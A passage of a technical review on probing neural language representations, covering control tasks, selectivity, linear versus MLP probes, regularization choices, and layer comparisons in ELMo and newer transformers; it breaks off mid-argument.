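Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees, and that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP for such a task. This is plausible, but a probe with two hidden layers may instead do some of the parsing itself, by learning from the annotated trees how words with certain features combine. That skill would also work on new sentences, and a control task built from random rules does not measure it.

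The bilinear probe does not memorize much more than the linear one, even though its selectivity is 6.6 and the linear probe's is 26.0. A good part of that difference comes from the bilinear probe's real-task accuracy, which is 8.2 points lower. Its control task also has a higher chance accuracy. After allowing for this, its control-task accuracy of 82.4% corresponds to memorized rules for words that make up about 74% of the text, compared with 67% for the linear probe.

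### Which words the two kinds of probe get wrong

Probes with nearly equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on part-of-speech tagging, all with default settings. They combined the results into confusion matrices, which count how often a probe predicts each tag for words with a given correct tag, and examined them by hand.

The MLPs did slightly better on many tags. Their largest gain came from telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases. In "rental equipment", for example, the annotators and the MLPs tagged "rental" as an adjective, while the linear probes tagged it as a noun. The distinction is subtle because English nouns can also modify other nouns, as in "office equipment".

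The linear probes were substantially better than the MLPs at recognizing singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labeled these as plural when they ended in -s, as in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Cara Operations Co." and "Dataproducts". Each name refers to a single company, and the annotators tagged every word in it as singular.

Hewitt and Liang offer a possible explanation for this. The vector for "Systems" may contain one sign that the word is plural in form and another that it is part of a name. An MLP can detect the two signs separately and combine them into the tag for plural proper nouns, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP's prediction reflects a combination that the probe made, and a researcher would learn less from it about how ELMo represents names.

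They did not test this hypothesis, and they give examples of the errors rather than counts. The mistake looks more like a general rule applied too widely than like memorization, since a probe that had memorized how annotators tag "Systems" in company names would get such cases right. It therefore illustrates a risk of complex probes that control accuracy measures only indirectly.

### Twenty-five newer models in six languages

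Results from ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, may not hold for the transformers that replaced it. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison on 25 transformer models, from BERT Base (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used annotated text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, and tested each model only on languages it was trained on.

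Li and Subramani's probes predict a word's lexeme and its inflection. The lexeme is the base form, so "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme. The inflection is the grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, and has eight possible values in the English data. The input to the probe at each layer is the vector at the word's position, or at its last piece if the model splits the word into several.

Their linear probe uses ridge regression, which finds the best weights in a single calculation:

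*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *X* is the vector of one training word, and the matching row of *Y* has a 1 in the column of the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. The term *λI*, with *λ* = 0.01, keeps the weights from growing too large. Multiplying a new vector by *W* gives a score for each answer. The other probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units, compared with 1,000 in the 2019 experiment. Li and Subramani trained it step by step with weight decay and used its loss on a validation set to decide when to stop.

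For the control task, they gave each distinct word form a random label, so "walk" and "walked" received separate draws. They then computed selectivity for both probes and subtracted:

linear separability gap = selectivity of the MLP − selectivity of the linear probe

A negative gap means the linear probe is more selective. By the same formula, the default ELMo1 results for part of speech have a gap of 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5 points. The table gives English results, converted to percentages, for one small model and one larger one. Depth is the layer's position in the network, from the start (0%) to the end (100%).

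| Model and property | Depth | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP selectivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, inflection | 0% | 93.4 | 94.1 | 34.8 | 13.9 | −20.9 |
| | 50% | 97.7 | 98.3 | 55.6 | 41.6 | −14.0 |
| | 100% | 95.1 | 96.0 | 60.9 | 53.6 | −7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 0% | 91.2 | 92.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | +0.9 |
| | 50% | 97.4 | 97.7 | 48.2 | 41.4 | −6.8 |
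| | 100% | 96.2 | 95.8 | 49.7 | 46.3 | −3.4 |
| BERT Base, lexeme | 0% | 85.8 | 90.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 | −6.9 |
| | 50% | 66.5 | 80.8 | 13.4 | 6.9 | −6.5 |
| | 100% | 50.7 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 6.8 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 0% | 86.4 | 86.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| | 50% | 79.6 | 85.7 | 14.6 | 7.9 | −6.7 |
| | 100% | 74.9 | 56.8 | 11.7 | 6.0 | −5.7 |

For inflection, the pattern resembles part-of-speech tagging on ELMo. Halfway through BERT Base's layers, the MLP's real accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the linear probe's, while its control accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 42.1%. Across all models and languages, the MLP was less selective on average, though the difference ranged from almost none to large.

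For lexemes, the MLP was often much more accurate than the linear probe. Halfway through BERT Base, its accuracy was 14.3 points higher, but its control accuracy was 20.8 points higher (73.9% versus 53.1%). Li and Subramani infer that some of the extra accuracy reflects memorization. The gain therefore may not mean that the layer stores base forms in a non-linear way.

They describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero throughout, largely because a word form nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task is close to a lookup table. This description is only roughly true. Halfway through the networks, the linear probe's lexeme selectivity in English was between 4.7 and 17.2 points, depending on the model, compared with 41.6 to 59.4 for inflection. In Chinese it was practically zero at every depth, and in Russian it reached 22.2 points.

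### How far the newer results support the older ones

Li and Subramani interpret a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's additional capacity picks up spurious correlations. For lexemes, the MLP's advantage cannot come from having more weights. If all 7,848 base forms in the English data are possible answers, the linear probe for BERT Base has 768 × 7,848 weights, or about 6.0 million. The MLP has about 0.55 million, because everything passes through its 64 hidden units. It still learned more of the random labels. This may be due to the non-linear step or to the different training methods, since the two probes minimize different measures of error. Hewitt and Liang trained all their probes with the same optimizer, so their comparison is cleaner in this respect.

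The linear probe and the MLP also differ more on some categories than their average accuracies suggest. Averaged over the layers of BERT Base, the linear probe recognized 75.9% of English superlatives, such as "largest", and the MLP recognized 93.9%. For singular nouns, which are far more common, the figures were 97.1% and 97.4%. Superlatives make up only 0.5% of the English data, so a large improvement on them barely changes the overall score. The MLP may have memorized the few superlatives in the data, but the linear probe may also have missed them because ridge regression tends to fit rare categories poorly. Selectivity for the whole task does not distinguish between these explanations.

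Some results go against the general pattern. In English, the MLP was more selective than the linear probe for inflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 58.8 points against 48.3 a quarter of the way through the network. The MLP may have trained badly on this model, since at the start of the network it predicted inflection with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe. In French, the linear probe was more selective at a quarter of the depth of the same model, with 46.3 points against 26.0 for the MLP.

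Li and Subramani discuss Turkish as an exception. For several models, the MLP was more selective than the linear probe, especially for lexemes, and they take this as a sign that an MLP can extract additional information there. Their accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation. At the start of a small model trained only on Turkish, the linear probe predicted the lexeme with 97.8% accuracy and had a selectivity of −0.2 points, while the MLP had an accuracy of only 60.1% and a selectivity of 17.5 points. The MLP was worse than the linear probe at both tasks, but more so at the control task, which raised its selectivity. The Turkish data contains 20,881 words with 11,680 distinct forms, or fewer than two examples per form on average, which is very little for training an MLP.

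These cases show why a positive gap should count in an MLP's favour only if the MLP is at least as accurate as the linear probe on the real task. With that condition, the newer results agree with the older ones for most models and layers. The differences are generally smaller than the 21.5 points on ELMo1, which is unsurprising because the newer experiments used a much narrower hidden layer and different tasks.

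Other recent work often finds that MLPs bring no gain in accuracy. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for misconceptions using macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every category equal weight. The MLPs did worse in 11 of 12 combinations of model and condition and never beat the linear probes by more than 0.012. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports similar results for detecting false answers in Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. MLPs sometimes did much worse, most likely because they overfitted small and unbalanced training sets. Neither paper measures selectivity in its comparison, but there is little reason to prefer an MLP when a linear probe is at least as accurate.

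Selectivity matters more when an MLP probe scores high. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes on six language models, using a task about the colours of objects. The correct answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked guesses at least 82% of the time in every model. Probes trained on the control task did as well or better in all six. The task has only about eight possible colours, so a probe could do well by learning which colours occur as answers, without using any information in the vector about the particular object.

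## How rank, hidden size, dropout and other limits change selectivity

The default MLP probes have 1,000 hidden units and no regularization. Researchers can limit a probe's ability to memorize by shrinking it or changing how they train it. Hewitt and Liang tested several such limits on probes of the ELMo1 vectors, starting from the default settings each time, and measured accuracy on both the real and control tasks.

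| Limit | Default | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or hidden size, part of speech | 1,000 | 45, 10, 4, 2 |
| Rank or hidden size, dependency edges | 1,000 | 100, 50, 10, 5 |
| Dropout probability | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Weight decay constant | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Maximum training steps | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

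Rank and hidden size determine which functions a probe can represent, while dropout and the other limits only affect which of those functions training finds.

### Limiting the rank of a linear probe

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it can use. The linear probe's matrix *A* has 45 rows, one for each tag, and 1,024 columns, one for each number in the vector. To limit its rank to ℓ, Hewitt and Liang write it as a product, *A* = *LR*, and train *L* and *R* instead. The matrix *R* has ℓ rows and 1,024 columns, so it reduces the vector to ℓ numbers. The matrix *L* has 45 rows and ℓ columns, and it computes the 45 scores from those numbers. With ℓ = 10, the probe computes all 45 scores from ten weighted sums of the numbers in the vector.

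The linear probe's matrix has 45 rows, so its rank cannot exceed 45. The default setting of 1,000 therefore allows the same functions as a setting of 45, and only the settings 10, 4 and 2 restrict the probe. The bilinear probe's matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, so all four of its rank settings restrict it. At rank ℓ, its score is *h*ⱼᵀ*LRh*ᵢ, which reduces each of the two word vectors to ℓ numbers before comparing them. At rank 50, the probe has 102,400 weights instead of 1.05 million.

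Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on real tags from 97.2% to 97.0% and its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0%. Selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0 points, the highest value among the part-of-speech probes in the paper's main results. On the 40,117 development tokens, the limited probe predicted about 80 fewer tags and about 2,900 fewer random labels correctly.

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) give a likely reason for this difference. They trained a matrix that reduces each vector to *d* numbers, together with an MLP that predicts the label from those numbers. They repeated this for every *d* from 1 to 32, then for 64, 128 and larger values, and recorded the smallest *d* whose accuracy was within five points of the best. The table gives their results for ELMo1.

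| Task | Real accuracy | Dimensions needed | Control accuracy | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93% | 5 | 88% | 256 |
| Dependency label | 93% | 3 | 40% | 512 |
| Dependency edge | 84% | 13 | 82% | 17 |

In dependency label prediction, the probe receives two linked words and chooses one of 45 relations between them, such as subject or object. The control task assigns a random relation to each pair of word types.

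For part of speech, the real tags need five dimensions and the random labels need 256. A probe limited to ten dimensions can therefore learn most of the real tags but only a fraction of the random labels. The tolerance of five points is generous, though. When Hernandez and Andreas replaced the MLP with a linear probe, it scored 94% at rank 5 and 97% without a limit, so five dimensions miss some of what the vectors contain about part of speech.

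For dependency edges, the real task and the control task need nearly the same number of dimensions, so a rank limit can do little to separate them. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control task is too easy because it has only three rules.

### Ten hidden units instead of a thousand

Hewitt and Liang limited the number of hidden units in MLP probes. The table compares the default part-of-speech probes with the ones they selected for high accuracy and selectivity. The weight counts follow from the matrix sizes and leave out bias terms.

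| Probe | Rank or hidden size | Weights | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45 (no limit) | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 10 | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 | 1,000 | 1.07 million | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1 | 10 | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2 | 1,000 | 2.07 million | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP-2 | 10 | 10,790 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

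Cutting MLP-1 to ten hidden units removed 99% of its weights. Its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 12.2 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual MLP probes, which have hundreds of hidden units or a thousand, are much larger than the task requires. The ten-unit MLP-1 is still less selective than a linear probe with no limits.

The linear probe of rank 10 and the MLP-1 with ten hidden units have the same number of weights, and both reduce the vector to ten numbers. They differ only in a few bias terms and in the function *g*, which sets negative values to zero in the MLP. Yet the MLP's control accuracy is 16.6 points higher. By the earlier formula for control accuracy, the MLP's score corresponds to memorizing words that make up 78% of the text, compared with 59% for the linear probe. The small MLP also memorizes more than the full linear probe,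 which has over four times as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much probes with different architectures can memorize.

The geometry of the two probes may explain why *g* matters so much. A linear probe gives each label one convex region of the ten-dimensional space, so if two points receive a label, every point on the straight line between them does too. Singular nouns may well fit into one such region. But the words that were randomly assigned the label 17 are a mixture of nouns, verbs and adverbs from all over the space, and a convex region that contains them all will also contain many other words. With *g*, the region for a label can have dents or consist of separate pieces, so the probe can fit scattered words more closely. Hewitt and Liang did not test how much of the 16.6 points this accounts for.

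### Dropout makes linear probes more selective but not MLPs

Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes in 2019. Hewitt and Liang applied it to the input of the linear, bilinear and MLP probes, and to every hidden layer of the MLPs. The table compares the default probes with probes trained with a dropout probability of 0.4, which means each value in those inputs and layers had a 40% chance of being set to zero at each training step.

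| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 → 97.1 | 71.2 → 67.3 | 26.0 → 29.8 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 → 97.5 | 92.8 → 93.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 → 97.4 | 93.2 → 94.1 | 4.2 → 3.4 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 → 90.4 | 82.4 → 73.7 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 → 93.8 | 93.0 → 93.1 | −0.7 → 0.7 |
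| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 → 94.7 | 92.0 → 93.5 | 1.9 → 1.3 |

With dropout, all four MLPs became better at predicting random labels. Selectivity rose only for the dependency MLP-1, because its accuracy on real parents improved more than its control accuracy. Selectivity changed by less than one point for the part-of-speech MLPs, so another draw of the random labels might reverse those changes. The table is better evidence that dropout fails to make MLPs selective than that it makes them less selective. Other dropout probabilities led to the same conclusion for part of speech. For dependency edges, a probability of 0.6 improved the selectivity of MLP-2 but not of MLP-1.

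Hewitt and Liang call the result surprising and do not test an explanation. One possible explanation is that the MLPs have capacity to spare. With a dropout probability of 0.4, about 600 of the 1,000 hidden units remain active at each step, and MLP-1 can reach a control accuracy of 80.6% with only ten hidden units. Dropout may also improve control accuracy by helping an MLP recognize words. It discourages a probe from relying on details specific to one training example, and a word's random label is the same in every example of that word.

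The linear probe has no such spare capacity. Dropout on the inputs of a linear model acts roughly like a penalty on large weights, so a probe that is already too small for the lookup table then stores less of it. This would explain why control accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the linear probe and 8.7 for the bilinear probe, but it is also conjecture.

*Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that dropout reduced memorization in both MLPs and convolutional networks, and that adding hidden layers reduced it in MLPs. But in part-of-speech tagging on ELMo1, neither dropout nor a second hidden layer lowered the control accuracy of MLP probes. A regularizer that reduces memorization in other networks may therefore not keep a probe from memorizing word types.

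### Weight decay works best for dependency edges

Weight decay adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. A weight's benefit grows with the number of tokens it helps with, but its penalty does not. A probe with weight decay should therefore keep general rules and the labels of very common words, and lose the labels of rare words first.

Hewitt and Liang found that the right constant can make a probe both accurate and selective, especially for dependency edges. With a constant of 0.1, MLP-1's accuracy on real parents fell from 92.3% to 90.5% and its control accuracy fell from 93.0% to 84.3%, so selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2 points. However, the probe lost the accuracy advantage that was the reason for using an MLP. A bilinear probe with a constant of 0.01 did better on both measures, with 91.0% accuracy on real parents and a selectivity of 7.9.

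Weight decay helped the bilinear probe in a different way. Its accuracy on real parents rose from 89.0% to 91.0%, and its control accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.1%. Selectivity therefore increased from 6.6 to 7.9 because the probe modeled the real task better, not because it memorized less. The default bilinear probe was probably overfitting, which would also explain why dropout improved its real accuracy.

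Hewitt and Liang note that every method that worked did so only for a narrow range of constants, and that it is unclear beforehand which value to use. They also did not normalize the weight decay constant by batch size, so 0.1 may be a stronger or weaker penalty in another implementation.

### Fewer training sentences and fewer training steps

A general rule should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions, so Hewitt and Liang tried to make probes more selective by training them on less data. Zhang and Bowman had used the same idea to separate trained encoders from untrained ones. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 4,000 sentences (about 95,000 tokens) and on 400 sentences (about 9,500 tokens). This raised selectivity for part of speech while accuracy on real tags stayed high. The method is of little use for dependency edges, because accuracy on real parents fell considerably.

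Some of the selectivity gain on part-of-speech tagging comes from the training sample's smaller vocabulary, which lowers the ceiling on control accuracy. If the share of test tokens whose words occur in the training sample drops from 97% to 80%, selectivity can rise by up to 15 points even if the probe memorizes equally well. Scoring control accuracy only on test words that occur in the smaller sample would remove this effect.

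Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps. In part-of-speech tagging, it had little effect on selectivity, even at 1,500 steps. The probe may well have learned the labels of common words by then, and those words determine most of the score. The default of 100,000 steps covers the data about 40 times, so 1,500 steps cover about 60% of the training sentences once, or some 570,000 tokens. At its usual frequency in newspaper text, "the" occurs about 24,000 times in that many tokens, and a word that makes up one token in 10,000 occurs 57 times. For dependency edges, early stopping did improve the selectivity of the MLPs.

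### Why a small gap between training and test accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually regularize a model to close the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. A large gap means the model has learned details of the training examples that don't help on new data. Hewitt and Liang point out that closing this gap is not enough to make a probe selective. A probe that memorizes a label for each word type can also do well on the test sentences, because the same words appear in them.

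A probe that has memorized the random label of every word in the training text scores 100% on training tokens and about 97.5% on test tokens. This gap of about 2.5 points would usually mean that a model is well regularized, but the probe has learned only a lookup table. If every token had its own random label, the gap would be about 87 points.

Choosing regularization by test accuracy can favour memorization. If knowing each word's usual tag improves predictions on new sentences, the settings with the best score will be ones that let the probe learn those tags. The dropout results for MLPs fit this explanation, since real and control accuracy rose together for all four probes.

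To expose this kind of memorization, a test has to hold out words, not just sentences. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes comparing a probe's results on test words that occurred in its training data with its results on a comparable set of words that did not.

A researcher can also prevent the problem by using training and test sets that share no words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses such a split to study how language models count the characters in a word. A probe that had memorized the count for each training word would do no better than chance on the test words, so the paper argues that control tasks are unnecessary in its setting. The split suits character counting because there are plenty of words for every count. It is less suitable for part-of-speech tagging because English has only a few dozen common prepositions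 and even fewer articles, and a training set without "the", "of" and "in" would not be representative of the language.

### Conflicting figures in the 2019 paper

Anyone who wants to reproduce the selective probes will find that the 2019 paper gives different settings in different places.

| Item | In the running text | In the results table or a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of the default bilinear probe | 16.7 | 6.6 |
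| Hidden size of the chosen part-of-speech MLPs | 45 | 10 |
| Limit on the chosen dependency MLP-2 | Weight decay of 0.1 | Hidden size of 50 |
| Number of methods for limiting a probe | 6 | 5 |

The default bilinear probe's selectivity is almost certainly 6.6, since a second set of results for the same probe gives 6.7. The value with dropout is 16.7. Someone who takes 16.7 as the default will conclude that dropout did not change the bilinear probe's selectivity, when it more than doubled it.

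In Hewitt and Liang's table, the chosen bilinear probe has a selectivity of 7.9, while the one with dropout has a selectivity of 16.7 and is 0.6 points less accurate. Dropout therefore worked better for this probe, which contradicts their claim that the right choice of probe leads to considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases. In the abstract of the published version, they call dropout ineffective only for MLPs, which fits the table much better.

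The hidden size of the part-of-speech MLPs is more likely 10 than 45, since the paper also gives 10 in its introduction and in another passage of its results. The conclusion about counting weights would hold either way. With 45 hidden units, MLP-1 would have about 48,100 weights, close to the full linear probe's 46,080, but its control accuracy would be 80.6%, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe.

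It is unclear whether the dependency MLP-2 used weight decay or a small hidden layer. The probe scored 92.8% on real parents and 89.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 3.0 points, but this result cannot count as evidence for either method until someone repeats the experiment. The number of methods varies between five and six, probably because rank and hidden size are sometimes counted separately.

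The formula for rank contains two slips as well. The paper gives *R* one column for each word in the vocabulary, but the multiplication requires one column for each number in the vector. The paper also gives *A* a single row in the dependency task. A one-row matrix has rank at most 1, so limits between 5 and 100 would have no effect.

### Rules of thumb from a sweep of 10,000 settings

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They trained part-of-speech probes on vectors from multilingual BERT, using English, French and Spanish text with 15 to 17 tags per language. They varied the learning rate, the number of training steps, the weight decay and the size of the probe, and averaged each result over four random seeds. Their advice for obtaining selective probes comes down to a few rules:

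- Train for at least 24,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Stopping earlier can make a probe worse, and training much longer brings little improvement.
- Use a small amount of weight decay. A constant of 0.01 worked better than larger values.
- Prefer small probes, but not necessarily the smallest. Without weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units were more selective than linear probes.

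The advice about size partly contradicts the ELMo results, in which every linear part-of-speech probe was more selective than every MLP. The two experiments differ in the language model, the number of tags and the amount of training data, and no one has established which difference explains the conflict. The English data in the newer experiment has 177,000 training tokens, less than a fifth of the Penn Treebank training set, so an MLP had fewer examples to memorize each word from. The advice on early stopping is also specific to the setup. Zhu and Rudzicz used learning rates of 0.0001 and below, and a probe that learns slowly may still be poor at the real task after a few thousand steps.

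### Why the simplest probe is not the best one

Selectivity rose when Hewitt and Liang lowered the rank to 10, which might suggest lowering it as far as possible. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, show where that leads. They measured the complexity of a linear probe in two ways. One is its rank. The other is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix responds along one of its independent directions. Rank counts the singular values that are not zero, while the nuclear norm adds up their sizes. Training can penalize the nuclear norm directly by minimizing

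−Σ log *p*(tag | vector) + *λ* × (nuclear norm of the weight matrix)

where a larger *λ* produces a simpler probe. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 probes with different values of *λ* and 50 with different limits on rank.

Pimentel and colleagues compared several language models with one-hot codes, which identify each word type and contain no other information. One-hot codes were the best representation for the simplest probes. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, they produced higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. In English, one-hot codes were best for simple probes and the language model ALBERT was best for complex ones. Taken at face value, the results for simple probes would mean that a list of words encodes more grammar than a language model does, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

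Word identity is the most useful single clue in these tasks. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data was 86% accurate in English and between 72% and 87% accurate in the other languages. A very simple probe can use little more than this clue, and one-hot codes encode it directly.

One-hot codes also show that a low rank does not by itself prevent memorization. With these codes, the matrix *R* has a separate column for every word type, so training can place each word anywhere in the ℓ-dimensional space. Two dimensions are enough for a linear probe to memorize the whole training vocabulary. If the 45 labels are spaced evenly around a circle and each word is placed at the position of its own label, the correct label scores highest for every word. This rank-2 probe would reach the ceiling of about 97.5% on the control task. On the real task it could do no better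 than a table of each word's most frequent tag, which Zhang and Bowman found to be 89.9% accurate, so its selectivity would be around −8 points.

A low rank limits memorization only if word identity is hard to read from a few directions in the representation. This is true of the ELMo1 vectors, where the probe needed 256 dimensions to learn the random labels. It may not be true of another network, or of a layer close to the input, so researchers should measure control accuracy there before assuming it. Reducing the rank further makes no sense once accuracy on the real task has started to fall noticeably. The probe is then losing information about grammar, and a comparison between representations may favour the one that makes word identity easiest to read.

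Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy across the whole range of probe complexity instead of choosing one probe. A probe belongs to the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under this frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes a representation in one number. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* draws a similar curve for MLPs by restricting the rank of the hidden layer.

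Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the labels of individual tokens and measured how many of them a probe could fit in its training data, which let them place MLPs on the same scale as linear probes. Control accuracy, by contrast, is measured on held-out text, with labels that stay the same for each word type. Simple architectures again did about as well as complex ones on part of speech. The differences between representations were clearer in full dependency parsing, where the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText word vectors and 0.32 for one-hot codes. This suggests that a harder task can reveal more about what a language model has learned than further tuning of the probe can.

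### Probe size and regularization in recent work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 vary the size or regularization of a probe, but few measure the effect on control accuracy. Li and Subramani used a hidden layer of 64 units, a weight decay of 0.01 and early stopping, and their MLP was still usually less selective than their linear probe. They never varied these settings, so their results do not show which of the three limits helped. For inflection in BERT Base, the MLP had 49,664 weights and the linear probe had 6,144. The linear probe's rank could not exceed eight because there were only eight possible answers.

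*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained linear probes on TabPFNv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, with regularization penalties that varied by a factor of 10,000. It did not use a control task. Averaged over 45 datasets, accuracy rose by about 0.3 between the eighth and ninth layers at every penalty, and the paper concludes that this jump is a property of the representation. That conclusion is reasonable for such a large difference between layers. Stable accuracy would be weaker evidence in a task where the same items recur in the test data. When the hidden layer of the part-of-speech MLP-1 on ELMo1 shrank from 1,000 units to ten, its accuracy was also stable, but its control accuracy changed by 12 points.

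*What are They Thinking?* (2026) plots accuracy against probe size for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Separate plots show accuracy at each layer after training with random labels or random vectors. Testing whether a larger probe gains more on the real task than on a control requires varying probe size on both.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test whether extra probe capacity is useful in vision-language-action models, which control robots. Its probes are MLPs of increasing width, trained to predict either how much of a task remains or a shuffled version of those labels. Extra capacity counts as useful only if it improves predictions of the true labels significantly more than predictions of the shuffled ones. This criterion is sensible, but its strength depends on the shuffling method. If the shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over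 to new recordings, a probe of any width will score near chance on them in held-out data, so the comparison cannot detect memorization that does carry over.

Researchers must also choose whether to tune the control probe separately. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives each control probe the same regularization penalty as the corresponding real probe. Its control labels depend on a state's position in the model's written reasoning, which a probe could exploit in that task. With the same penalty, the control score measures how much the probe actually in use can learn from position. A separately tuned control probe might score higher, but the gap between the real and control scores would then partly reflect the difference in regularization.

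*Steerable but Not Decodable* uses an MLP with 1,024 hidden units rather than a smaller probe, and accepts a positive result only if the probe also passes a selectivity test. This makes sense when the aim is to find information that a small probe might miss. It is less suitable for part of speech on ELMo1, where the large MLPs all had selectivity below five points and would fail almost any such test, even though a linear probe of rank 10 predicts the same tags with 97.0% accuracy.

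## What selectivity adds when layers are compared

Researchers often train the same probe on every layer of a network to find out where a property is easiest to read. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 56 studies that report where probes worked best, most commonly in the middle layers. Even when its design stays the same, the probe itself affects the comparison if it can memorize more from one layer than from another, as Hewitt and Liang found in ELMo.

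### A small lead for ELMo's first layer

ELMo first computes a vector for each word from its letters alone. Two recurrent layers, ELMo1 and ELMo2, then mix in information from the rest of the sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, tested both layers with a linear part-of-speech probe, which scored 97.3% on ELMo1 and 96.8% on ELMo2. ELMo2 was better at distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words, scoring 69.0 against 67.4 for ELMo1. The paper concluded that syntax is represented better in lower layers and meaning in higher ones.

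Later studies found similar results. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), part-of-speech accuracy peaked in the first layer of a recurrent network, the second layer of a transformer and the third layer of a convolutional network. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues used linear probes on a wide range of tasks and found that the first layer of recurrent networks was consistently the most useful.

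A linear probe on ELMo1 gets 71.2% of the control task's random labels right, so it can make considerable use of word identity, and it may be able to do so more on one layer than on the other. This casts doubt on the ELMo paper's claim that its experiment is a "direct test" of the representations because a linear classifier adds little capacity of its own.

### An untrained layer that tags almost as well

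Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo1 and ELMo2 with Proj0, a baseline used earlier in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019). Proj0 passes ELMo's letter-based word vectors through a recurrent layer that is the same size as ELMo's but has random weights. Each resulting vector combines information from the word and its neighbours, but the layer that combines them is untrained.

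Proj0 is partly trained, however, because it starts from word vectors taken from the trained ELMo. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* tested such vectors on analogies. Those from a four-layer ELMo solved 74.2% of the grammatical analogies, such as "bird is to birds as goat is to goats", but only 11.5% of those about meaning. Proj0 therefore starts with considerable information about word endings, which helps with tagging.

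The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for all three representations. They report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy.

| Task and probe | Representation | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| | ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
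| Part of speech, MLP-1 | Proj0 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| | ELMo1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | ELMo2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | Proj0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| | ELMo1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| | ELMo2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | Proj0 | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| | ELMo1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| | ELMo2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

In part-of-speech tagging, ELMo2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than Proj0 with a linear probe, and 0.1 points less accurate with an MLP. From accuracy alone, one might conclude that training had taught ELMo's second layer nothing about parts of speech. Dependency edges don't raise this problem, because both trained layers are clearly more accurate than Proj0.

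### The word-identity explanation

Hewitt and Liang propose that ELMo1's lead over ELMo2 may have little to do with how well either layer represents parts of speech. Their argument has three steps:

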